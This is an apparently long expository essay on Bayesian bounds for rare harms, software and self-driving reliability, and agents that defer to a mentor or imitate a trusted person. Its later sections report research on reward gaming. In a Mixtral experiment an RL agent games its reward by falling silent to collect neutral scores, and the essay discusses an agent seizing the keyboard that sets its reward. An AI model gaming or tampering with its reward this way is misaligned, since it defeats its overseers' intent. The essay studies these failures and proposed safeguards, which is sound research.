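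Simon Huttegger replied in 2015 that most of the worry disappears if convergence is understood as a claim about large but finite numbers of observations. Adam Elga pointed out in 2016 that the certainty comes from countable additivity, the rule that probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events add up. Bayesians who reject the rule need not be certain of convergence, but they also lose the usual proofs of it. Jessi Cisewski and colleagues argued in 2018 that topological typicality is a poor guide to what a learner should expect. In a topologically typical sequence, the frequency of ones swings forever between values near 0 and values near 1, so a learner who expected such sequences could not expect stable frequencies.

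The last reply seems the strongest, since nobody wants a learner that expects frequencies never to settle. But it defends the learner's expectations, and a harm bound needs to hold in the actual environment. The floor partly avoids Earman's charge because its failure probability is calculated under the true model, not under the prior, but the charge applies again when the user chooses α.

A user who wants only an averaged guarantee doesn't need to guess P(i*). Each model's failure probability is at most α divided by its prior weight, and never more than 1, so the average failure probability is at most the sum, over all models, of the smaller of α and the model's weight. If the weights halve from one model to the next, so that the hundredth model has the same weight as the 100-bit truth, setting α to 1/2,048 makes this sum about 0.6%. If the hundredth model is true, it starts far outside the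 plausible set, and until data raise its weight, the guardrail doesn't account for any danger that only this model predicts. This failure barely affects the average, because the prior gives the hundredth model and all later ones a combined probability of about 10^-30.

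## How much data rare harms require

Most of the evidence about a rare harm consists of occasions when it could have happened but did not. Suppose an action has the same unknown probability of harm, p, on every trial, the trials are independent, and all n trials so far have been harmless. Each possible value of p is then a model that assigns this record a probability of (1−p)^n.

### What a clean record shows

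With a uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 alike, the posterior density is proportional to (1−p)^n. Integrating it gives three results:

posterior probability that p is above x = (1−x)^(n+1)

posterior predictive probability of harm on the next trial = 1 ÷ (n+2)

probability that the next m trials are also clean = (n+1) ÷ (n+m+1)

Setting the first expression to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three", for n above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After 1,000 trials without harm, the limit is 0.3%.

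The rule also works without a prior. If p were above 3/n, the probability of seeing no harm in n trials would be below 5%. So whatever the true value of p, the chance that the rule sets a limit below it is less than 5%.

The third result is that after n clean trials, the probability that the next n are also clean is only (n+1) ÷ (2n+1), or just over one half. After 1,000 clean trials, for example, the chance of another 1,000 would be 5% if p were 0.003 and 90% if p were 0.0001, and both values are still possible. Averaged over the posterior, the chance is about 50%.

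A guardrail that must limit total risk to 10% over 10,000 actions, with nothing set aside for δ, needs a threshold of one in 100,000. By the rule of three, that takes 300,000 clean trials, thirty times the number of actions. The plausible-set bound needs even more data. Suppose the class contains 1,000 equally weighted rates (0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on) and δ is 5%, so α must be below 0.00005. The model with a 1% rate then stays in the set for about 940 clean trials, whereas the rule of three excludes that rate after 300.

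The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to represent ignorance, puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. After 1,000 clean trials, it gives a predictive probability of harm of 0.0005 instead of 0.001, and a 71% chance of another 1,000 clean trials instead of 50%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites such disagreements between priors as a reason to put all the available information into the prior. It also warns that cautious upper limits can be counterproductive in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes a related point about combining upper limits. If harm requires two independent parts to fail together, and each has 1,000 clean trials, multiplying their upper limits gives 9 × 10^-6, while multiplying their posterior means under the uniform prior gives about 10^-6.

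### Why testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini apply this reasoning to requirements such as fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour in civil aircraft. They do not consider that requirement excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

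With a flat prior on the failure rate per hour, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. Establishing a median time to failure of 10^9 hours therefore requires 10^9 hours of testing without failure, which would take about 114,000 years with one copy of the system or 114 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

A stronger prior shortens the test needed, but then nearly all of the conclusion comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that must have a median time to failure of 10^6 hours, meaning a 50% chance of surviving that long, and that has run for 1,000 hours without failing. One of their example priors gives the system a 45.8% chance of surviving 10^6 hours before the test, and the test raises this to 50%. In their other example, the chance starts at 49.9%.

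Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns. In one command and control system, total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution.

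Littlewood and Strigini think that combining other kinds of evidence can justify a stronger prior, but not ultra-high confidence. One kind is the record of a development method that has succeeded on all n of its previous projects. Starting from ignorance, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n+1) ÷ (n+2), so ten successes out of ten leave a one in twelve chance of failure. A mathematical proof also helps, but it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. They suggest designing the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on such software alone, and cite British nuclear guidelines under which the assumed failure probability of safety-critical software is never below 10^-4 per demand.

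The software may be that reliable, but this argument implies that no one could know it before a great deal of operational use.

### Miles without a fatal crash

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does the corresponding calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars' fatality rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality. This figure follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 × 10^-8 is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

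| Goal, at 95% confidence | Fatalities | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Detect a 20% improvement on human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

Power is the probability that the test detects a real improvement. Without the 80% power requirement, the fatality figure in the last row falls to about 5 billion miles, but the test would miss the improvement half the time. A fleet of 100 cars would take around 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as fatalities, so the same fleet could meet the first goal for injuries in two months.

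Even a car safer than human drivers could easily fail the 275-million-mile test. If its true fatality rate were half the human rate, it would have only a 22% chance of finishing without a fatality. At a tenth of the human rate, the chance would be 74%.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish safety before release by test-driving alone, and recommend adding simulation, other kinds of testing and pilot studies. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) agree that road testing alone takes too many miles, but object that earlier calculations ignored what engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. They propose a way to use that knowledge without assuming too much.

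### The worst prior that fits the evidence

Their method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and other reliability researchers have developed. In CBI, an assessor makes only the few statements about a system that they have evidence for, such as a 90% chance that it has no faults, rather than specifying a complete prior. The method searches all the priors that agree with those statements for the one that gives the least favorable answer. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) defines the result for a claimed failure rate as the lowest posterior confidence in the claim under any of these priors.

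Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the failure rate is exactly zero, says nothing about how the other 10% is spread, and then observes 1,000 clean trials. If the whole 10% sits on a single rate x, the expected failure rate after the trials is

0.1 × x × (1−x)^1000 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × (1−x)^1000)

Spreading the 10% over several rates cannot produce a higher value, because the result is a weighted average of the values for the separate rates.

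| Failure rate x if there is a fault | Chance of 1,000 clean trials | Posterior probability of a fault | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 90% | 9.1% | 0.9 × 10^-5 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 3.9% | 3.9 × 10^-5 |
| 0.005 | 0.7% | 0.07% | 0.4 × 10^-5 |
| 0.01 | 0.004% | 0.0005% | 0.005 × 10^-5 |

The worst case is a rate of about 0.00104, where the expected failure rate is 3.9 × 10^-5. A much higher rate would almost certainly have shown up in the trials, and a much lower one would do less damage. This expected failure rate is about 25 times lower than the 0.001 that a uniform prior gives.

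The bound requires both the belief and the trials. Without the trials, the worst-case expected rate would be 10%. If no belief were stated, there would be no useful limit, because a prior could put all its weight on a rate close to 1, and no data would change that. If the evidence supported only 50% confidence in a zero failure rate, the worst case after the same trials would be 2.8 × 10^-4, seven times as high as with the stated belief.

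The worst prior depends on the question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that using the worst prior for one question to answer another gives an optimistic result. In the example, the prior that is worst for the expected failure rate gives a 96.2% chance that the next million trials pass without a failure. The worst prior for that chance gives 90.1%, because it allows for a fault with a rate of about 7 × 10^-6, which 1,000 trials would hardly ever reveal.

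A single failure can invalidate the guarantee. It proves that the failure rate is not zero, and the assessor has not said how the remaining 10% of the prior probability is distributed, so the worst prior now puts the rate close to 1. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that more clean trials cannot restore the guarantee. The assessor needs evidence for further statements, for example that even a faulty system probably has a very low failure rate.

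Salako and Muhammad also measure how many more trials are required without a complete prior. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 clean trials are enough for 99% confidence that the next 46 will be clean. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, with boundaries at 10^-6 and 10^-4. Under the worst prior consistent with those probabilities, the same confidence requires 46,861 clean trials. The difference of about 42,000 trials comes from the smooth shape of the uniform prior, for which the assessor may have no evidence. If there is one failure, the two totals are 9,229 and 52,320.

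Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that self-driving cars have at most a tenth of the human fatality rate. Under the worst prior, about 76 million miles without a fatality would make the assessor 95% confident that the cars are no worse than human drivers. The rule of three requires 275 million miles. An assessor who was 95% sure at the start would need no test miles. CBI identifies the beliefs a safety claim depends on, but the evidence for them has to come from other sources.

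CBI also gives a weaker kind of guarantee than the plausible-set bound. The figure of 3.9 × 10^-5 is an average over two possibilities, that the system has no fault (the more probable case) and that it has a fault that makes it fail about once in a thousand trials. If the system has the fault, its failure rate is about 26 times the reported figure.

### Learning about harm from harmless observations

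All these calculations use only whether each trial was harmful. A learner can do much better if its models also predict harmless measurements, because those measurements may distinguish between models that disagree about harm.

In Bengio and colleagues' exploding bandit, rewards are normally distributed. Suppose an arm's rewards have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, an incorrect model has a mean of 2 and the same variance, and the bandit explodes if a reward exceeds 6. The risk per pull is 2.9 × 10^-7, but 3.2 × 10^-5 under the incorrect model. If the learner records the size of each reward, the log-odds in favor of the true model rise by 0.5 nats per pull on average, so the odds go from even to 100 to 1 in about nine pulls. If it records only whether the bandit exploded, the log-odds rise by about 0.00003 nats per pull on average, and the same change takes about 150,000 pulls.

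This inference assumes that the same law governs both ordinary rewards and the extreme ones that cause harm. Consider a third model that agrees with the true one except that one pull in 1,000 causes an explosion, whatever the arm's usual rewards. The learner can rule out a sudden exception like this only by counting harmless pulls, and nine of them reduce the model's odds relative to the true model by less than 1%. If the third model starts with 1% of the weight and α is 0.005, it stays in the plausible set for about 700 harmless pulls. Until then, the bound cannot fall below 0.1%, which is about 3,500 times the true risk.

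Harmless data can reveal gentler departures from the assumed law. A logistic distribution looks much like a normal one with the same mean and variance, but its heavier tails would make an explosion about 400 times as likely. The two also differ slightly over ordinary rewards, so about 450 of those rewards would on average be enough to reach odds of 100 to 1 against the logistic model. This only helps if the learner's class contains that model.

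Engineers make similar inferences when they test a structure under greater stress than it will undergo in use. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this requires an identifiable stress factor and a system whose response varies continuously with that factor. Software normally has neither, because its failures come from particular combinations of events that may look unremarkable.

Another way to use structure is to test a system's parts separately. Suppose harm occurs only if two safety channels fail on the same input. Showing that each channel has a failure rate of at most 10^-3 takes about 3,000 trials per channel without a failure. If the channels fail independently, this suggests a joint rate of at most 10^-6, which would take about 3 million trials to show directly.

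Experiments with separately written programs found that they fail together more often than independence implies, partly because some inputs are hard for every program. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and two programs each fail on a tenth of those, independently of each other, and never on the rest. Each program then has a failure rate of 10^-3, but both fail together at a rate of 10^-4, a hundred times the 10^-6 expected if their failures were independent across all inputs.

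### Applications to learned systems

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies these methods to language models. It observes that developers mostly evaluate these models with benchmarks, whereas reliability depends on the operational profile, the mix of requests that users make. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of routine requests and 5% of medical ones. If medical requests rise from 1% to 20% of the total, the overall failure rate rises from 0.15% to 1.1%, although the model has not changed. A clean record under the first mix therefore does not justify the same limit on the failure rate under the second.

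The independence assumption also needs checking. If 1,000 trials without a failure are ten situations, each repeated a hundred times with the same outcome, they provide only as much evidence as ten trials, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 26% instead of 0.3%.

Frequent updates also make old records harder to use. Suppose an old system had a 50% chance of a zero failure rate and a 50% chance of failing on half its trials, and its developer is certain that an update made it no worse. Using the old probabilities as the prior for the new version can make the developer overconfident, even though it seems cautious. After 1,000 clean trials, the developer would be practically certain that the new version never fails. But if the update reduced the possible failure rate from one half to 0.001, the same trials would leave a 27% chance of a fault.

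*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a self-driving car's safety monitor, which decides whether to let a planned maneuver proceed. In the paper's illustrative log, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. A coarser log would record four failures without distinguishing the two kinds. Salako and Muhammad prove worst-case bounds for both kinds of log and find that coarse data can produce dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor tries to use the data conservatively.

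Even with a detailed log, someone must judge what counts as a failure. If the monitor brakes and no harm follows, the safe outcome does not show whether braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe simulating the car's path, and sometimes the reactions of other road users, to reconstruct what would have happened without braking. The evidence then depends on the simulation as well as the drive, and their bounds do not include the uncertainty the simulation adds.

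## Acting, refusing and asking for help under the bound

A guardrail that blocks an action also blocks the harmless trials that could show the action is safe, as in the example with models A, B and C. If A is the true model, the action has only a one in a thousand chance of causing harm, but the guardrail may still block it forever.

Running the trials anyway may cause irreversible harm if C is true, so it is not a general solution. Refusing isn't always safe either. A guardrail can reject every available action, as some did in the exploding-bandit experiment, but a self-driving car on a highway cannot do nothing. Several researchers therefore let the agent hand the decision to a mentor, a person or trusted program that already knows how to act in the environment.

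### Traps

A trap is a state that permanently ruins an agent's prospects. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two environments to show why no learning method can deal with traps unaided. In one environment, action a earns a reward of 1 every round, and action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the actions are swapped.

The agent has no data when it makes its first choice, so it picks action a with the same probability, p, in both environments. That choice lands it in the trap with probability 1−p in one environment and p in the other, and at least one of these is a half or more. In that environment the agent loses, on average, at least about half of what it could have earned, however long it runs. A safe action that earned nothing would not help, since an agent that always took it would lose everything it could have earned in both environments.

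Regret is the gap between the reward an agent earns and what the best policy would have earned. A typical guarantee in reinforcement learning is that average regret per step goes to zero, but the example shows that no agent can achieve this in both environments. The problem remains with a prior, because an agent with low regret averaged over the prior can still lose everything in the less probable environment.

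In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They find that most researchers avoid it by assuming that an agent can recover from any error, for example because the environment resets after each episode. A less obvious way to make this assumption is to compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. By that measure, an agent that has entered Hell is performing perfectly, since every action there is equally bad. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for low regret of this kind across broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

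### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter's agent tries to earn reward while avoiding risks it doesn't understand. At each step it does the following:

1. It updates the posterior weights of its environment models. It also keeps a posterior over models of the mentor, which it updates only when the mentor acts.
2. It forms its shortlist of top-ranked environment models, which together hold more than a chosen share β of the posterior weight.
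3. For each policy (a complete plan for responding to whatever happens), it finds the lowest expected reward under any model on the shortlist. It then picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest.
4. It decides whether to follow that policy or let the mentor choose the next action.

Suppose the agent has to choose between a fast and a slow way of doing a job. The values below are expected future rewards, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

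| Model | Posterior weight | Value of fast plan | Value of slow plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 |

With β at 0.95, the shortlist contains A and B. The worst case is 0.8 for the fast plan and 0.6 for the slow one, so the agent picks the fast plan. With β at 0.995, C joins the shortlist, the fast plan's worst case drops to 0, and the agent picks the slow plan, whose worst case is 0.5.

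To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one environment model and one mentor model at random from its posteriors, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve if both models were correct. The agent asks for help if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0. The margin could be uniform between 0 and 2, for example.

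Suppose β is 0.995 and the agent is sure the mentor would use the fast plan. If it draws A, the mentor's value of 0.9 is 0.4 above the agent's 0.5, so it asks with probability 20%. If it draws B, the gap is 0.3, so the probability is 15%. If it draws C, it does not ask. Overall, it asks about 19% of the time.

This lets the agent learn when it would otherwise keep refusing out of ignorance. If the mentor uses the fast plan and nothing goes wrong, the agent gives C less weight and may eventually use the plan itself. If the mentor knows that C is true and uses the slow plan, the agent learns that the mentor does not favor the fast one. Once it is sure of this, it asks only about 5% of the time.

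### Leaving new events to the mentor

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result, the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem, gives the earlier bound on the probability that their agent causes an event E for the first time. The proof uses the altered copy of the true model that predicts zero reward forever once E happens and has c times the true model's prior weight.

Until E happens, the copy's posterior weight also stays at c times that of the true model. By the floor on the true model's weight, with probability at least 1−δ,

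weight of the copy ≥ c × δ × P(i*) at every time until E happens

The models left off the shortlist have a total weight below 1−β, so the copy is on the shortlist whenever its weight is at least 1−β. The floor ensures a weight that high when δ is (1−β) ÷ (c × P(i*)).

While the copy is on the shortlist, any policy that would cause E immediately has a worst-case value of 0. If another policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the agent asks the mentor. Therefore

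probability that the agent never causes E for the first time ≥ 1 − (1 − β) ÷ (c × P(i*))

For example, suppose P(i*) is 0.01 and c is 0.1. With β at 0.99999, the agent leaves E to the mentor with probability at least 99%, but lowering β to 0.999 reduces this lower bound to 0. If the guarantee started from a posterior in which the true model had a weight of 0.5, a β of 0.9995 would be enough for 99%.

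Nobody has to describe E or recognize it when it happens. The class of models only has to contain the altered copy. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, and by considering only events that a program can detect within similar limits. The same β also covers many events at once. If the true model's weight never falls below the floor, the agent avoids being the first to cause any event whose c is at least 0.1, so the failure probability does not add up over events.

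The theorem also applies to harmless events, such as the first time the agent sends an email. Once the mentor has caused an event, the altered copy for that event predicts zero reward. Cohen and Hutter assume that true rewards are always above some positive minimum, so the next reward eliminates the copy. One precedent may not be enough, because "the agent sends a second email" is also a simple event that has not yet happened. A very high β can therefore make the agent depend on the mentor for a long time.

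A corollary is that, as β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action the mentor would never take, provided the models can detect such actions. This differs from having the mentor watch the agent and veto its mistakes. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognize that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves.

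Cohen and Hutter also argue informally, and only as motivation, that pessimism could discourage an agent from tampering with its own reward. Suppose that in one model the reward is whatever number someone enters at a keyboard, and in another it is how satisfied the operators are. A pessimistic agent with both models on its shortlist would expect little reward from seizing the keyboard, because the operators would be unhappy.

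### Matching the mentor without copying it

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and the probability of asking for help goes to zero. If the mentor's policy kept being better under models that retain some weight, the agent would keep asking with at least some fixed probability. It would then see enough of the mentor's behavior to forecast accurately what happens under that policy. The mentor's policy would have nearly the same value under every model on the shortlist, so the agent's policy would be about as good, because the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value. In the full proof, any remaining advantage for the mentor must lie ever further in the future, where discounting makes it negligible.

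The result does not establish how long this takes. It also compares the two policies from the agent's current state, so an agent stuck in a trap matches a mentor who would be stuck there too. Plaut and colleagues therefore count it among the guarantees that disregard earlier errors. Any assurance that the agent stays out of traps has to come from the precedent theorem.

Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether the agent would become indistinguishable from the mentor as β approaches 1. They show that it does not with an example in which the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, so the mentor's expected value is always 0.75. The agent's own policy is deterministic. If it alternated between heads and tails, its value just before each tails would be

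0.5 + 0.5 × γ ÷ (1 + γ)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. At γ = 0.9 this is about 0.737, slightly below the mentor's 0.75. To keep up with the mentor at every step, the agent has to choose heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

An observer starts with even odds between a fair coin and one slightly biased toward heads. If the mentor makes every choice, Ville's inequality implies that the chance of the observer ever becoming 99% sure that the coin is biased is at most about 1%. When the agent is running, the observer is certain to become that sure if the bias is suitably small. The precedent theorem still holds, so for β close to 1, it is very probably one of the mentor's own flips that brings the observer to 99%. An agent that respects precedent can therefore create a situation in which an ordinary action by the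 mentor causes something that would have been very unlikely under the mentor alone.

### Delegation with a bound on regret

Kosoy does bound regret, but under much stronger assumptions. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent gives equal prior weight to N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the behavior of an advisor, who plays the mentor's role. The advisor never enters a trap and always chooses the best long-term action with a probability above some minimum.

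The agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior, plans for a fixed number of steps as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. It permanently discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the action is safe under all of them, because the advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise the agent delegates to the advisor.

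This check also uses the worst case over credible models, but here the agent judges safety from the advisor's behavior. The regret bound includes a term proportional to η × N for the risk of discarding the true model. The plausible set's failure allowance, α ÷ P(i*), has the same form because P(i*) is 1/N, which makes the allowance α × N.

Kosoy measures time by the effective horizon, 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. Making the horizon 10,000 times longer lowers the bound on the share of reward lost by a factor of ten and raises the number of delegations by about the same factor. But with ten times as many hypotheses, the horizon must be more than a million times longer to keep the same bound. The main theorem bounds regret averaged over the hypotheses, and Kosoy notes that the bound for each particular environment is larger by another factor of N,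 the number of hypotheses.

In return, Kosoy's agent can do much better than its advisor. If every action is safe, even an advisor who acts at random meets the conditions, and the agent still approaches the best possible reward.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use similarity between situations instead of a posterior. They assume that copying what the mentor did in another situation adds at most L × d to the chance of catastrophe, where d is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant. The agent asks for help when its situation is too far from any it has seen the mentor handle. It can learn without observing a catastrophe or the risk of one.

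Plaut and colleagues require the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor to go to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. This is stricter than requiring low average regret, which can still allow a catastrophe. For example, if the chance of catastrophe on each step is 1/√T, it goes to zero as T grows. Yet over 10,000 steps it is 1% per step, and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

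They first prove that similarity alone is not enough. In general, an agent that doesn't keep asking at a steady rate is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. They also prove that if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn from examples when mistakes are harmless, both the total extra risk and the rate of asking can go to zero.

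The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. It compares the agent and the mentor from the same starting point, with each following its own path, so regret includes all the reward the agent loses by falling into a trap. The average regret goes to zero, but slowly if describing a situation takes many numbers. With n numbers, it is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)) after T steps. Ignoring constants, reducing it to 0.1 takes 10,000 steps with one number and 10^22 steps with ten.

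### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

An agent that only has to imitate a person doesn't need a model of the environment. The imitation learner of Cohen and colleagues keeps a posterior over models of that person, the demonstrator. It sets the probability of taking each action to the lowest value that any plausible model assigns to that action. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks the demonstrator for help.

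For example, suppose there are two actions and two plausible models. One gives the actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The learner takes the first action with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.1. If the models agreed exactly, it would never ask.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the learner asks less and less often. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step,

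expected total of θ³ over all time ≤ number of actions × (24 ÷ P(i*) + 12) ÷ α³

where i* is now the true model of the demonstrator. Apart from the number of actions, the right-hand side is the same as in their bound on the errors of the plausible models. That bound limits squares, and the extra power of θ reflects the fact that the learner sees what the demonstrator does only when it asks.

The true model stays in the plausible set with probability at least 1 − α ÷ P(i*). As long as it does, the learner's own probability for an action is never higher than the demonstrator's. Asking can add at most θ times the demonstrator's probability, so the action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's. If θ is 4% at each of 100 steps, any sequence of actions becomes at most 1.04^100, or about 50, times as likely. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator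 would then have at most about a one-in-20,000 chance. This assumes that the environment responds to an action the same way whoever chose it.

Nobody knows θ in advance, so Cohen and colleagues use the limit on the total of θ³ to prove a general version, the Preserving Unlikeliness theorem. Its bound falls very slowly as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator, roughly with the cube of the logarithm of the event's probability.

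### The travel-agent test

Cohen and colleagues tested the learner on the travel-agent problem described earlier, with 531,441 models and α at 10^-14. Each of the three clients quit if the restaurant recommendations became more than 100 times as likely under some other set of preferences as under the client's own.

In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the learner asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. A client needed a recommendation on only three eighths of the steps, so the learner asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations. Twenty runs without a lost client are limited evidence of safety. If the chance of losing at least one client in a run were 14%, there would still be about a 5% chance of losing none in 20 runs.

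The proven bounds are far too loose to predict these results. With 17 possible actions and equal prior weights, the bound on the total of θ³ is about 2 × 10^50. The actual total can't exceed the expected number of requests, about 487, so the bound is more than 47 orders of magnitude too high. It implies a limit of about 6 × 10^19 requests in 32,768 steps, although the learner can ask at most once per step. The bound would rule out asking at every step only in runs of more than about 10^50 steps.

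The Preserving Unlikeliness theorem is even weaker in this example. To limit an event's probability to 1% over one run, it requires the event to have a probability of about e^(−3×10^20) under the demonstrator. The theorem is therefore useful in practice here only for events that the demonstrator would never cause.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models often train a base model to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward while penalizing large departures from the base model. The penalty is the relative entropy of the new policy with respect to the base model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this method can fail if the base model is a Bayesian imitator that uses the posterior predictive.

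Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but the imitator cannot rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.5%. A new policy that also takes the action 0.5% of the time has a relative entropy of 0 with respect to the imitator, but an infinite relative entropy with respect to the trusted person. Good imitation limits how badly the imitator predicts the person, but the imitator can still give some probability to actions the person would never take.

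The general proof resembles that of the precedent theorem. For any simple event that has not happened yet, each model of the person has a counterpart that matches it until the event happens and then follows some plan that earns nearly the maximum reward. If the change adds k bits to the model's description, the altered model has at least 2^-k times the original's weight, and data from before the event cannot change that ratio. Once the event happens, the imitator therefore gives the plan a probability of at least 2^-k. Switching to the plan then adds at most k bits of relative entropy in total, or 0.69k nats, however long the new policy follows it. A limit of 20 nats would allow a change of about 29 bits.

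In Cohen and Hutter's agent, an altered model of this kind makes an unprecedented event look disastrous, and the agent avoids it because it plans for the worst case. Here the altered models make it look possible that the person would start maximizing reward, and the agent exploits that possibility. More training data hardly helps, because as data accumulate, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

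Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when another program rated the student's replies as positive. Mixtral was the base model and also wrote the student's replies. The agent could depart from the base model by at most 10 or 20 nats in total per conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early and then said nothing. The student also fell silent, and the program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same behavior but could not fully sustain it. GPT-3.5-turbo, as judge, preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the silences were at least as frequent, although the average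 departure per token was smaller.

A budget of 10 nats roughly lets the agent normally do something that the base model would do with a probability of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations features a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. The experiment supports the claim that an agent with a small budget can steer an imitator into simple behavior that the people it imitates would not show. It does not test whether plans with nearly maximal reward are simple, and Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian learner.

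The proposed remedy is to measure the agent's departure from a cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the plausible set gives it. While the true model is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person does. The agent's relative entropy with respect to the person is therefore no larger than with respect to the cautious imitator, so a limit on the second also limits the first. Both are infinite if the agent gives any probability to an action that the person would never take.

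Under this scheme, the agent must be free to refuse or ask for help, because the cautious imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1. If 10% of the probability is missing at each step, an agent that always acts uses at least 0.105 nats per step, so a budget of 10 nats lasts at most 94 steps. Cohen and colleagues expect the constraint to keep an agent's performance well below the best it could reach. They could not test the constraint on a language model because nobody has a practical way to compute the cautious imitator.

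## When the true environment is not among the models

Every guarantee for the pessimistic agent, the guardrail and the imitator requires a class that contains the truth. If the class leaves it out, the plausible set cannot include it, however small α is. The posterior weights still sum to 1, so the learner will come to rely on some false model or group of models.

### The closest model takes over

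With independent data, the log-odds between two false models still follow a random walk:

average change in the log-odds of model i against model j = (relative entropy of the truth with respect to j) − (relative entropy of the truth with respect to i)

Posterior weight moves toward the model closer to the truth, as measured by relative entropy. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on a limited set of models, which Berk calls the asymptotic carrier and which can contain more than one model.

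*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves for much larger classes that the posterior gathers around the closest model, provided the prior puts enough weight near that model and the class is not too complex. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which prior weight near the closest model alone is not enough.

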